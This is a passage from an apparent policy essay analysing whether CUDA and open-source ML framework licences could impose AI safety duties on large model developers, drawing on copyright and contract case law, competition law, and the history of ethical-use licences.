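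The Linux Foundation presented the change as a way to simplify compliance and encourage adoption. This is consistent with Contractor and colleagues' concern that restrictive terms drive developers away. Nvidia also has its own reason to want its models used widely, since it sells the chips that run them. It still does safety work for open models. In October 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft published guidance on the risks of open models, and Nvidia released a set of tests with other partners, according to Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026). But a company can use Nvidia's models under OpenMDW without following the guidance or running the tests.

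The owner of a released model can't easily reverse such a change. As a supporter of OpenMDW pointed out in *For Approval*, models already released keep the licence text they came with. If Nvidia restored the guardrail clause for Nemotron 4, developers could still use Nemotron 3 without it.

### PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow

PyTorch's licence is short, permissive and in the BSD style. Users must keep the notices and must not use the contributors' names to endorse a product. JAX uses Apache 2.0, and so does TensorFlow, as a participant on PyTorch's forum mentioned in *Question about PyTorch license or SPDX tag*. None of these licences restricts what people build, requires a safety test, or lets the owner audit a user. Apache 2.0 ends a user's patent licence if the user sues over patents in the software, but it has no similar clause for dangerous conduct.

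The PyTorch Foundation's governing board couldn't add a safety duty by itself. The foundation's charter, which the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Participation Agreement* reproduces as amended in January 2026, doesn't let the board set or change PyTorch's licence, or change the agreement that contributors sign. Those decisions belong to the project's technical side. The board could apply pressure, because it can remove PyTorch's lead maintainer by a four-fifths vote. It also helps to protect and license the PyTorch trademark, but a company doesn't need the trademark to train a model.

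The companies with seats on the PyTorch Foundation's board would have their own interests. When Meta handed over PyTorch in 2022, the foundation's founding members were AMD, Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia (Linux Foundation, 2022). Several of them train large models and would have to obey the new duty. The foundation has also publicly supported licensing without restrictions on use. It launched the OpenMDW licence with the Linux Foundation in 2025, and PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* presents the absence of such restrictions as an advantage.

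Many people and organisations hold copyright in PyTorch. Debian, a project that packages free software for Linux, lists Meta, several individual developers, and institutions including New York University, DeepMind, NEC and the Swiss research institute Idiap. The Linux Foundation counted more than 2,400 contributors by 2022. But PyTorch's maintainers probably wouldn't need everyone's consent to add a safety clause to a new version, because the BSD terms let anyone combine the old code with new code under stricter terms, as long as they keep the old notices.

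But the maintainers could use copyright to enforce the new clause only for the new code. Suppose 3% of the code in version 2.16 were new. A developer who ignored the safety duty would still have permission to use the other 97% under the old licence, and could write replacements for the rest. To withdraw the old permission, the maintainers would need the agreement of everyone whose code they wanted to restrict. Even that might not be enough, since users already have copies and the BSD licence doesn't provide for withdrawing permission.

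Google would find it easier to change JAX's licence. Outside contributors keep their copyright but must sign an agreement that lets Google use and redistribute their work, according to JAX's contributor guide. Google based this agreement on the Apache Software Foundation's, so it probably has the right to release a new version on different terms. It couldn't revoke the licence on existing versions, because Apache 2.0 grants an "irrevocable" copyright licence.

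CUDA's terms can apply to PyTorch users even though PyTorch's own licence imposes almost no obligations on them. Debian keeps its CUDA build of PyTorch separate from the ordinary one because it depends on Nvidia's proprietary toolkit. A developer who trains a model with PyTorch on Nvidia chips is therefore subject to both sets of terms, and Nvidia could add a duty to its own terms without asking PyTorch's contributors.

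### Adding one safety duty to the CUDA licence

Suppose Nvidia added this sentence to the next CUDA licence: "Anyone who uses this software to train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a safety framework." An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. The duty would be fairly modest, because the developer would only have to publish a document, which could be vague unless Nvidia also specified its contents.

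The threshold would limit the duty to large projects. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds.

As a rough illustration, 30,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of capacity, would perform about 10^24 operations a day and reach 10^26 in about 96 days. A university laboratory with 100 such chips would need almost 80 years.

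The threshold could also miss some very capable models. Better training methods let developers get more from each operation, so a fixed threshold would miss more of these models over time. Nvidia could choose 10^25 instead, which the 30,000 chips would reach in about ten days, but this would bring in more developers whose models weren't especially capable. Nvidia would also have to decide whether to count earlier training. If a company took a model that someone else had trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and added 2 × 10^25 of its own, it would pass the threshold only if both counted. The clause wouldn't cover training on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, which don't need CUDA.

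Large developers often rent chips from a cloud provider, so it isn't obvious whom a licence condition on "anyone" would bind. The CUDA licence is an agreement between Nvidia and the person or company that accepts it. It lets a company's employees and contractors use the software on the company's behalf, but a cloud provider's customer is neither. If the provider installs the driver and the developer installs the toolkit on the rented machine, each may have accepted the licence for its own part. If the developer gets CUDA components inside another company's application, it may know only that company's terms, which must be consistent with Nvidia's. Nvidia and a cloud provider may also have a separate contract that changes these arrangements.

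The cloud provider might then argue that it didn't train the model, and the developer that it never accepted the licence. Nvidia could prevent this by placing the duty on whoever directs the training run and requiring cloud providers to include the same duty in their customer contracts.

Nvidia couldn't add a safety obligation to the CUDA 13.3 licence on its own, because both sides must sign any amendment, but it could attach one to the next version. Developers could stay on 13.3 for a while, but new generations of chips generally need newer drivers and tools. The companies that train the largest models tend to want the newest chips, so Nvidia could bring many of them under the new terms within a few years. PyTorch's maintainers have less leverage, because their users can modify an old version themselves to keep it working on new hardware.

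Nvidia may also end the existing licence if it decides to stop providing CUDA in a country or decides "in NVIDIA's sole discretion" that continued use is no longer commercially viable. It could try to end the old licences on the second ground and offer new ones containing the safety duty. A court might not accept that a customer's lack of a safety framework had made CUDA commercially unviable, particularly while Nvidia was still selling chips to that customer.

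Anyone could check whether a company had published a safety framework, but Nvidia would find it harder to learn whether the company had crossed the threshold that required one. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it has sold to large customers, but not how they are used. A customer with 30,000 chips might spend three months training one model, or training 50 smaller ones and answering users' requests. Sales records are even less informative when chips are rented, because the buyer is the cloud provider, not the company using them.

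The CUDA licence requires users to supply "reasonably requested information" about their compliance. Nvidia could therefore ask its largest users each year how many operations their biggest training run used. A company that refused to answer would be breaking the licence, but one that gave a false figure might not be caught. The CUDA licence has no audit clause like the one in the enterprise agreement, so Nvidia would need to add one or rely on cloud providers and former employees to report violations.

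If Nvidia found a violation, it would send a notice, and the developer would have 30 days to publish a framework before Nvidia could terminate its licence. The period is reasonable for this duty, because the developer could still comply late. It would work badly for a duty to test a model before release, because a test done 30 days after the notice might come long after the release.

A developer that still refused would have to stop using CUDA and destroy its copies. A company that serves its model from Nvidia chips would lose the software that runs the service as well as the software that trained the model, and would have to shut the service down or move it to other chips. Nvidia might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, particularly on a customer that spends billions of dollars on its products.

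Termination would do less harm to a company that had released an open-weight model. The CUDA licence doesn't claim ownership of trained models, and terminating it doesn't affect applications that the developer has already lawfully distributed. People who had downloaded the model could keep running it under their own CUDA licences. Nvidia couldn't recall the model that had prompted the complaint, though it could stop the company from training its next one on CUDA.

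## Whether courts would enforce a safety condition

If Nvidia ended a developer's CUDA licence for failing to publish a safety framework, the developer might keep using the software, and Nvidia would have to ask a court to stop it. Courts have enforced licence terms that require companies to publish source code or keep copyright notices. But a duty to test a trained model has much less to do with copying software, which weakens a claim for copyright infringement. The owner could still sue for breach of contract.

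### Condition or promise

Robert Jacobsen wrote software for controlling model trains and gave it away under an open-source licence, the Artistic License. A competitor, Matthew Katzer, copied and modified some of the files. *Breach of Conditions in Free and Open Source Software Licenses May Constitute Copyright Infringement* (Berquist, 2008) explains that the licence required Katzer to describe his changes and include the licensing information, and he did neither. The trial court treated this as a possible breach of contract, which creates no presumption of irreparable harm, so it refused to order Katzer to stop.

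The Federal Circuit overturned that decision in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). The licence let people copy the software "provided that" they met its terms, and California contract law treats those words as creating a condition, according to the intellectual-property blog Filewrapper. Katzer might therefore have copied the files without permission. The judges also thought an owner could reasonably ask for disclosure instead of money.

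Nvidia could use the same words: "You may copy this software provided that you publish a safety framework." But that wording may not be enough in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where Nvidia, Google and Meta are based. The Federal Circuit heard Jacobsen's appeal only because the dispute also involved a patent, and it had to work out how the Ninth Circuit would decide the copyright question. Two years later, the Ninth Circuit set a stricter test in *MDY v. Blizzard*.

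Blizzard's terms for its online game World of Warcraft banned bots, programs that play on a person's behalf. MDY sold a bot called Glider. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider infringed its copyright, because their computers copied the game into memory while they were breaking the terms. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the term is a condition and the breach involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. Using a bot did not meet this test. The court said that without this limit, an owner "could designate any disfavored conduct during software use as copyright infringement".

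Skipping a safety test resembles using a bot. A careless developer copies CUDA exactly as a careful one does, and they differ only in what they do with the trained model. The Ninth Circuit did suggest that failing to pay for software might be infringement, because payment is so closely connected to commercial licences. An owner could combine this with the reasoning in Jacobsen's case to argue that safety tests are the price of the software. A court would probably resist, since owners could then call any conduct they required a price.

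PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV ad industry* describes a 2022 order that gives another reason for doubt. In a dispute over GPL software in televisions, federal judge Josephine Staton read *MDY* as creating a presumption that most breaches of a licence are only breaches of contract. She put the GPL's duty to provide source code in this category. If a duty to disclose the licensed program's own code is only a promise, a duty to test a model trained with the program almost certainly is too. But Staton was deciding only whether the case belonged in federal court, and another judge could prefer the approach in *Jacobsen*, which treated similar disclosure duties as conditions.

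An owner would therefore do better to tie its safety terms to the act of copying. Here is how a court applying *MDY* might treat some possible terms:

| Term | Connection to copying | Likely claim after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Include this notice with every copy you distribute | Direct | Infringement |
| Install copies only at sites that have passed a security audit | Fairly close | Uncertain |
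| Permission lasts a year, and the owner renews it only after receiving test results | Direct once the year ends | Infringement, if the developer keeps using the software |
| Test every model you train with this software | None | Breach of contract |
| Report accidents involving your model | None | Breach of contract |

The one-year permission would suit CUDA better than PyTorch, whose users already have copies under a licence with no time limit.

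Nvidia could also strengthen its case by ending the licence, which it may do if a developer doesn't fix a breach within 30 days. The developer would then have no permission to make new copies, and in the Ninth Circuit even the temporary copy a computer makes when it runs a program can count as one. Missing the safety test would still be only a breach of contract, but continuing to use CUDA after the licence ended could be copyright infringement. The developer's best defence would be that it had met the duty, or that the duty was too vague for anyone to tell whether it had.

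### What an owner could win

Infringement gives an owner better remedies than breach of contract, but the difference has narrowed. The Ninth Circuit decided in 2011 that courts should no longer presume irreparable harm in copyright cases. Jacobsen failed to get an injunction when his case returned to the trial court, because he hadn't given enough evidence of harm. He and Katzer settled in 2010, and Katzer agreed to pay $100,000.

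A court deciding whether to grant an injunction also considers the public interest. A safety purpose could help here, since a judge may see more public benefit in enforcing a test for dangerous behaviour than in protecting a software company's sales. But Nvidia would still have to show harm to itself. It might argue that an accident caused by a customer's untested model would damage its reputation, though this would be difficult to prove before any accident happened.

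Monetary awards alone might not deter a large developer from breaching a safety condition. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, without proof of loss, if the owner registered the copyright in time. In the earlier invented example, obeying a safety duty costs $20 million, so a developer facing damages of $150,000 for one work would save money by ignoring the duty, even if Nvidia were certain to detect the breach. Nvidia could instead claim the developer's profits from the infringement, but the two sides would argue about how much of the developer's profit came from CUDA. A court order to stop using CUDA would be a much greater threat.

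Contract damages can be large if a software owner has lost business. SAS, which makes statistical software, sued World Programming in North Carolina for breaking a licence while developing a competing product. A jury awarded about $26 million, which the court tripled to $79 million under a state law on unfair trade practices. An appeals court upheld the award in 2017. Breaking a safety condition usually takes no sales from the owner, so Nvidia would struggle to prove a similar loss.

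One way to make damages easier to measure is to sell an exemption. Artifex offers its document software Ghostscript under either the GPL or a paid commercial licence. When it sued Hancom, a Korean software company, for using Ghostscript without following the GPL, a California court accepted in 2017 that the commercial fee could help measure the damages. If Nvidia offered CUDA without the safety duty for an extra $30 million, a developer who took the standard licence and skipped the tests would have avoided a known fee. But the exemption would also let the richest companies pay to avoid testing.

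Most successful open-source cases have concerned disclosure. FOSS Force's *Judge Signals Win for Software Freedom Conservancy in Vizio GPL Case* (2025) describes the first US lawsuit over the GPL, against Monsoon Multimedia in 2007. Monsoon settled within about a month and published its source code, so the court never ruled on the licence. A Munich court had already enforced the GPL in 2004, reasoning that anyone who broke its terms automatically lost the right to distribute the software. In 2024 a Paris appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay more than €500,000 for breaking the GPL.

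These rulings are evidence that free software can come with binding obligations. They are weaker evidence that courts would enforce a duty to test, because the courts could compare what a company had distributed with what the GPL required it to distribute. Judging whether red-teaming was adequate would require expert witnesses and a standard that the field might not agree on.

Some evidence suggests that courts will also respect bans added to an open-source license. Neo4j, a database company, licensed its software under the AGPL but added a ban on selling it. A rival deleted the ban and advertised its version as free and open source. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the rival had no right to remove the ban. However, the claim concerned misleading advertising, and the ban protected Neo4j's revenue rather than safety.

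### Who could bring the case

Only copyright owners can sue for infringement, which makes enforcement difficult for a project with thousands of contributors. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued the software company VMware in Germany over code he had contributed. A Hamburg court dismissed the case in 2016 because Hellwig hadn't shown precisely which parts of VMware's product came from his work, and his appeal failed in 2019. A PyTorch contributor who sued over a safety clause could have the same problem, but Nvidia wouldn't, because it owns most of CUDA.

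Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a US non-profit that promotes open-source software, is trying to establish that buyers can sue too. In 2018 it bought a Vizio television that contained Linux and other GPL programs but came without their source code. According to SFC's complaint, Vizio later sent six supposedly complete versions of the code, none of which would fully compile into a working program. SFC sued as a customer in 2021. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio ruling on General Public License compliance* (2026) notes that copyright holders had brought all the earlier US cases over these versions of the GPL.

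SFC says it is a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone outside a contract who may enforce it because the parties intended to benefit them. California courts ask whether the outsider would benefit, whether providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the contract, and whether a lawsuit by the outsider would fit the contract's aims. Vizio replied that the Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, had said that only copyright holders could enforce the license. Vizio also quoted SFC's Bradley Kühn, who had once written much the same thing.

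Judge Sandy Leal refused to dismiss *SFC v. Vizio* in December 2023. DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024) explains that she allowed the contract claim to proceed alongside federal copyright law. She also found nothing in the GPL that barred buyers from enforcing it. A few months later the Orange County Superior Court (2024) repeated that the licence's wording was "not so certain so as to preclude other interpretations".

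In December 2025 Leal ruled for Vizio on a narrower question. Vizio had asked whether the GPL required it to help users put modified software back on their televisions while keeping the televisions working. The Orange County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) held that it didn't, because the licence never mentioned such a duty. Leal noted that its drafters could easily have added one, and that California courts imply unwritten terms only when they are obviously necessary. Software Freedom Conservancy called the ruling irrelevant because it had never claimed that duty. It still argues that Vizio must provide the scripts used to install the software.

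Given the ruling, an owner can't expect a judge to fill in the details of a safety clause. The CUDA licence already requires some developers to protect the "privacy, security and legal rights" of users, but a court that followed Leal's approach probably wouldn't read those words as a duty to hire red-teamers. If Nvidia wanted a particular test, it would have to name the test, set a deadline and specify what developers must publish. Version 3 of the GPL is a precedent for such redrafting, since it expressly requires installation information for certain consumer products.

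SFC came close to winning on another argument. Vizio's televisions had a menu that offered source code on request, and Leal tentatively found in December 2025 that this had created a direct contract with SFC. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* reports that she tentatively rejected its third-party arguments, mainly on procedural grounds. But in February 2026 she decided that a jury must settle both issues, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*. The two sides disagreed about what the GPL's drafters intended, and about who had asked for the source code and when.

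The court dropped a January 2026 trial date because an older case needed more time (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). It then set the trial for 10 August. In early December, however, Software Freedom Conservancy still listed the case as ongoing, with a trial in "late 2026", so whether buyers can enforce the GPL appears to remain undecided.

Orrick's *Open Source Software Licenses* (2023) warns that if SFC wins, any later buyer of a product containing such software might be able to sue. The same rule could make a safety licence much more likely to be enforced. Suppose the model behind the letters to patients carried a duty to test for medical errors. Each clinic that used the letters might be able to demand the test, even if Nvidia didn't want to upset a valuable customer. A clinic would have reason to sue, since it might be liable for a mistaken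 letter.

Buyers would still have to prove a breach and ask for a useful remedy. Baker Botts expects SFC to have trouble proving a financial loss, but notes that the court could order Vizio to hand over the code. A court could similarly order a developer to publish its test results. Ordering a good safety test would be harder, because somebody would have to supervise the work.

The owner of new software needn't wait for the jury in SFC's case. It could state in the licence whether people who use the resulting models may enforce the safety duty. Letting them do so would add enforcers with more at stake than the owner, but it would also expose developers to weak claims from thousands of customers. Companies might then avoid the software for fear of lawsuits, even if they were happy to do the tests. An owner could reduce this danger by letting users demand the test results but not money.

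Treating a safety duty as a contractual promise may let people other than copyright holders enforce it. If SFC's claim were purely a copyright matter, Vizio would be right that only copyright holders could sue. The case can proceed because Judges Staton and Leal both found that a promise to provide source code goes beyond what copyright law requires. A promise to test a model goes even further beyond it. That makes a safety duty a poor basis for an infringement claim but a better basis for a contract claim, perhaps including one brought by users.

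### Whether a model's owner has anything to license

Copyright protects the human-written code that makes up most of CUDA and PyTorch. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that it probably protects neither a trained model's weights nor most of its outputs. An automated process sets the weights, and courts may regard them as purely functional and therefore outside copyright. US law also requires a human author, which is a further obstacle to protecting outputs.

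If nobody needs permission to copy the weights, a developer can't infringe copyright by breaking a licence's conditions. This could defeat even carefully written terms such as those in Nvidia's model licence of October 2025, which made all the user's rights "explicitly conditioned" on compliance.

The owner might still claim that the user accepted a contract. Henderson and Lemley see two obstacles. Someone who finds a chatbot's answers on a website can train a competing model on them without having agreed to anything. And some US courts, under a doctrine called preemption, reject contract claims that amount to copyright claims. In 1996 one appeals court let a company enforce a contract against copying its telephone listings, which copyright didn't protect. In 2022 another rejected a claim by the website Genius that Google had broken Genius's terms by copying song lyrics.

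Preemption threatens bans on copying more than it threatens safety duties. A term against using a model's answers to train a rival closely resembles copyright, while a duty to test the model is an additional promise of a kind that the Vizio rulings suggest can survive. Henderson and Lemley's argument therefore casts more doubt on the usual terms against competitors than on a promise to run safety tests, provided the developer actually agreed to it.

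Henderson and Lemley also point out that model developers had done little to enforce their terms. By 2024 some companies had suspended accounts, but none had sought damages or an injunction for breach. Licences for Stable Diffusion, for example, prohibited harassment and exploitation, yet many people used the model to create sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, not a model developer, eventually sued websites that offered this service. Companies large enough to train such models could easily have afforded lawyers, so Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers held back partly because their legal claims were weak.

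Their evidence doesn't rule out simpler explanations. A developer who gives a model away may not care enough to pursue strangers who misuse it, and a public lawsuit might draw attention to the harm the model had caused. Microsoft did sue a group in December 2024 for using stolen customer credentials to get around the safeguards on its AI image service, but it relied mainly on laws against computer intrusion and similar conduct. Those laws would be little help against a developer who had a valid CUDA licence but failed to run a required test.

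Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly and companies to rely more on technical safeguards, but neither is an easy substitute for a licence condition. They report that researchers removed ChatGPT's guardrails by spending less than a dollar on OpenAI's customisation service. A statute could give a licence duty the legal force that copyright lacks, as California has tried to do for labels on AI-generated content.

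The owner of a framework can avoid the problem with weights by attaching the safety duty to the framework's code. A developer needs permission to copy that code whether or not anyone owns the resulting model. As with behavioural use licences, though, the duty might not bind people who only download the finished model.

US copyright requires human authorship, so framework owners may also have no copyright in new features that an AI system wrote with little human involvement. This would be a problem for PyTorch's maintainers, because they could attach a safety condition only to new code.

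### How rivals can avoid the terms

A copyright owner can lose the right to enforce a valid copyright by trying to control too much. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a company sold software for designing the steel dies that cut cardboard. Its standard licence barred customers from developing competing software for 99 years. When a rival copied the program, an appeals court refused to enforce the copyright because the licence misused it to suppress competition. The court refused even though the rival had never agreed to the 99-year term.

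An ordinary safety duty shouldn't count as copyright misuse, because it would require developers to test their models but leave them free to build a competitor to CUDA. The Ninth Circuit has also read the misuse doctrine narrowly. In 2011 it let Apple restrict its operating system to Apple computers, because other companies could still write their own systems. If a safety clause banned translation layers on the ground that Nvidia couldn't monitor models running on other chips, a court might suspect that Nvidia was using safety to protect its sales.

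Rivals can also reproduce what a program does by writing their own code. When Google created Android, it copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a widely used programming platform. These lines, about 0.4% of the Java code at issue, named and organized tasks that programmers already knew how to request. Google wrote its own code to perform the tasks. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that the copying was fair use.

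A chipmaker could make a similar argument for copying CUDA's commands so that developers could move existing programs to its chips. Its case for fair use might be weaker than Google's, because Google had taken Java into the new market for smartphones, while a rival chipmaker would be competing with Nvidia for the same customers. The Supreme Court avoided deciding whether copyright protects such commands at all.

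EU law is clearer. In *SAS v. World Programming* (2012), an earlier case in the dispute over statistical software, the EU's Court of Justice held that copyright doesn't protect a program's functions, programming language or data formats. Someone with a lawful copy may study how the program behaves, and a licence can't take away that right. The EU's Software Directive also lets lawful users decompile a program (reconstruct readable code from the finished product) if they need the information to make an independent program work with it. They may decompile only the necessary parts, and mustn't use what they learn to write a substantially similar program.

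Nvidia therefore might not be able to enforce all of its ban on reverse engineering in Europe. The outcome can be quite different in the United States, where SAS won $79 million and the court enforced licence restrictions against a company that European copyright law had allowed to copy the functions of SAS's program.

These rights protect an alternative for developers who dislike the safety terms. If a lawful translation layer let them run CUDA programs without Nvidia's software, Nvidia's licence would no longer apply to that use. The safety duty's purpose wouldn't change this, because copyright law doesn't give owners more control over a program's functions when they have good intentions.

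### Competition law and safety

A company with a dominant product must also consider competition law. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, partly for requiring manufacturers that wanted its app store to promise not to sell any phone running an unapproved fork of Android. Google said the requirement protected developers and users from incompatible versions. The EU's General Court largely upheld the decision in 2022 but reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again, and in June 2025 an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended rejecting the appeal.

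A duty to test large models would be easier to defend than Google's rule, provided it applied equally to Nvidia and its customers. Requiring customers to test with Nvidia's tools, or to run approved models only on its chips, would be much closer to Google's conduct in the Android case. Selective enforcement could also cause trouble, because Google and Amazon both buy Nvidia's chips and design competing ones. Ending either company's CUDA licence would punish a safety breach but also cut off a rival's access to an important product.

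Courts have been sceptical of safety as a defence for restricting competition. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails, claiming those nails were dangerous. In 1991 the EU's lower court said that Britain had laws on dangerous products and authorities to enforce them, so it wasn't Hilti's task to remove competitors' nails on its own initiative. The US Supreme Court had taken a similar view in 1978, when a society of engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. It rejected that defence because it would not accept an argument that competition itself was harmful.

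Both cases involved restrictions that directly reduced competition, so they don't show that every private safety rule is unlawful. But they suggest that Nvidia would need to show what danger its rule addressed and why a less restrictive one wouldn't work. A court would probably accept a duty to publish test results more readily than a ban on doing business with developers Nvidia considered unsafe.

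If the companies on the PyTorch Foundation's board agreed on a safety duty together, they would also face antitrust risk, because several of them compete. Industry groups often set technical standards, but their members can abuse the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers packed a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of its standard code, and the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to them. Large AI companies could similarly exclude smaller rivals by choosing tests that cost $20 million, which those rivals couldn't afford. Open procedures and lower requirements for smaller models would reduce this risk.

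Nvidia has particular reason to be cautious. France's competition authority warned in 2024 about the AI industry's dependence on CUDA, and news organisations reported that the US Department of Justice was examining the company. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law, including the conditions China set when it approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox. None of these concerns was about safety terms, but a new duty for everyone who uses CUDA would give regulators another example of Nvidia's power over the industry.

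A law requiring the clause would put Nvidia in a much stronger position. The company could tell a competition authority that it was complying with the law, as long as the law left it little choice over whom to burden. Legislators could also set the penalties and give a public body the right to sue, so enforcement would no longer depend on Nvidia proving that someone else's unsafe model had harmed its business.

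## What happened when widely used projects changed their terms

Even a safety condition that courts would enforce achieves little if developers abandon the software to avoid it. Outside AI, the owners of widely used programs have tightened their terms many times, sometimes for ethical reasons and more often for money. These changes are rough natural experiments. The software stayed the same, so what users did next was probably a response to the new terms.

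### Bans on unethical use

The programmer Douglas Crockford wrote the "Good, not Evil" clause in 2002 and put it in the licences of several of his programs. According to Vice's *Open Source Devs Reverse Decision to Block ICE Contractors From Using Software*, Google stopped hosting one of them in 2009, and IBM's lawyers asked for an exemption. Crockford gave IBM and its "customers, partners, and minions" permission to use JSLint, a JavaScript error checker, for evil. When someone asked him to reconsider, he answered that anyone who couldn't tolerate the licence shouldn't use the software, according to an email in Debian's *The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil* (2010).

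The Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, barred the JSON licence in November 2016 because it wasn't an approved open-source licence. Its head of legal affairs, Jagielski (2016), conceded in *JSON License and Apache Projects* that users had raised no real "outcry", but gave projects until 30 April 2017 to replace software under the licence or do without it. The clause mainly inconvenienced organisations that read licences carefully. In 2022 the most popular program under the licence, a Java library for reading JSON files, moved to the public domain.

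Lerna, a tool for managing JavaScript packages, had a much more specific ban. In August 2018 Jamie Kyle, one of its developers, barred 16 organisations that worked with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), including Microsoft, Amazon and Johns Hopkins University. The other lead developers agreed at first, but less than 24 hours later Daniel Stockman, the only active core contributor, restored the MIT licence. In Changelog's *Lerna license change, a follow up*, Stockman called the clause "unenforceable" and its impact "almost 100% negative".

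The ban ended too quickly to show whether the 16 organisations would have stopped using Lerna, but it did show how easily such a term can divide a project. *Open Source Project Closes as a Political Protest on Immigration, then Re-Opens* (Meeker, 2018) reported that one contributor asked Lerna to remove all his work. Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, argued in *Shunning?* that the change had infringed the copyrights of contributors who hadn't approved it. His claim is debatable, because the MIT licence, like PyTorch's, generally lets people add terms.

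In September 2019 another programmer, Seth Vargo, tried withdrawing his code altogether. He had worked for Chef, a company whose software manages servers, and learned that it had a contract with ICE. Business Insider's *IT automation startup Chef says it will not renew its contract* valued the contract at $95,500 a year. On 19 September Vargo deleted code that Chef's products needed, and some customers' systems failed. GeekWire reported that Chef had them working again by the next morning. The Seattle Globalist's *Seattle tech firm to end ICE contracts after developer deletes code* explains that the company restored them using older versions of the code.

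Chef (2019) initially defended the contract, but four days after the deletion its chief executive announced that Chef wouldn't renew its contracts with ICE or US Customs and Border Protection. He also thanked employees who had argued for this over the previous year, so Vargo's protest wasn't the only cause. Vargo had kept his code from Chef for less than a day, and publicity probably did more than the outage to change the company's decision.

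Three days after Vargo's protest, the software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke released the Hippocratic License. An early version, quoted in Boing Boing's *The Hippocratic License* (2019), barred use by people who "actively and knowingly" harmed others in violation of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Perens objected that people disagree about ethics and that no court would uphold the clause. Version 2.1, from March 2020, sent disputes to arbitration under the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights, as Ehmke explains in LeadDev's *From open source to ethical source* (2020). The licence then had an outside standard and an outside judge, and a safety licence would need both. But The Turing Way's *‘Ethical Source’* describes the use of this and similar licences as "relatively limited".

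### Why open-source licences allow any use

Most of these bans conflicted with the Open Source Definition, the criteria that the non-profit Open Source Initiative (OSI) uses to approve licences. Clause 5 forbids discrimination against any person or group, which rules out Lerna's list. Clause 6 says a licence must not stop anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (OSI, 2006) explains that these clauses are meant to let as many people as possible contribute and to keep commercial users from being shut out. A licence may remind users of export laws but may not include those restrictions in its terms. The CUDA licence, which requires users to obey US export law, would fail for that reason alone.

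The definition applies less clearly to a safety duty. A rule requiring everyone who trains a very large model to publish a safety framework would still allow anyone willing to comply to work in the field, and OSI accepts copyleft, which also imposes duties. But the rule would burden one use of the software. Clause 9 also forbids restrictions on other software distributed alongside the licensed program, and a trained model arguably counts as other software. OSI would probably reject a licence with this rule.

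An older licence shows why supporters of open source dislike even well-meant exceptions. The University of California, Berkeley once prohibited the South African police from using a program for designing electronics. The ban outlived apartheid because people who had built on the program had to keep its terms. They would likewise have to keep a safety test required by a licence, even after the test was outdated.

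Richard Stallman's Free Software Foundation defends a similar rule on moral grounds. Its "freedom 0" is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. In *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*, Stallman compares a developer who restricts what people do with a program to someone who sells pens with conditions on what buyers may write. He also doubts that restrictions would work, because a licence against torture depends on courts, and a state that practises torture can have the lawsuit dismissed. He adds that because people disagree about ethics, developers would impose many different restrictions, and users would have to check the licence of every component they relied on.

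The last problem grows quickly with the size of a program. Suppose a product contains 300 components and each has a 2% chance of carrying its own ethical restriction (both figures are invented). The chance that none does is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%, so almost every such product would need a legal review. In their 2024 conference talk *Why FOSS Must Be Discrimination Free*, Berkus and Smith likewise defended clauses 5 and 6 as necessary for packaging and distributing open-source software, and called them "not a moral requirement".

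Some of these objections are weaker against a safety duty. If the main frameworks adopted one standard clause, a company would have to study it only once. An AI developer is also much easier to sue than a government that practises torture. But Stallman's objection to the power itself would still apply, since the owner of PyTorch would be deciding how strangers must do their work.

### The ethical-source movement's reply

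Ehmke and others formed the ethical-source movement to defend licences that restrict harmful use. They argue mainly that developers share responsibility for what others do with their work. In *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source*, Ehmke (2020) retells a story by the computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley in which a stranger pays a locksmith handsomely to open a safe. The locksmith asks no questions, and the stranger uses the plans inside to build a superweapon. Ehmke argues that governments use open-source software for mass surveillance and other abuses, so its authors can't claim to be neutral.

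Ehmke also thinks the open-source movement is addressing the problems of an earlier era. Stallman began his campaign in the 1980s after he couldn't get the code for a printer. The University of Colorado's *Coraline Ada Ehmke, Ethical Open Source* summarises a talk in which she said, "Richard Stallman wanted a printer driver," whereas her movement wants to keep its work from being used in human rights abuses.

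Kyle Mitchell, a lawyer who writes about software licensing, answers the practical objections in *Ethical Licenses Talking Points*. To the complaint that ethical terms reduce adoption, he replies "That's the point", because the licence has failed if unethical users adopt the software. He thinks the terms may even attract contributors, because some programmers won't publish their work if anyone can use it for anything. Most open projects need only a few committed developers, so it doesn't matter if the majority stays away.

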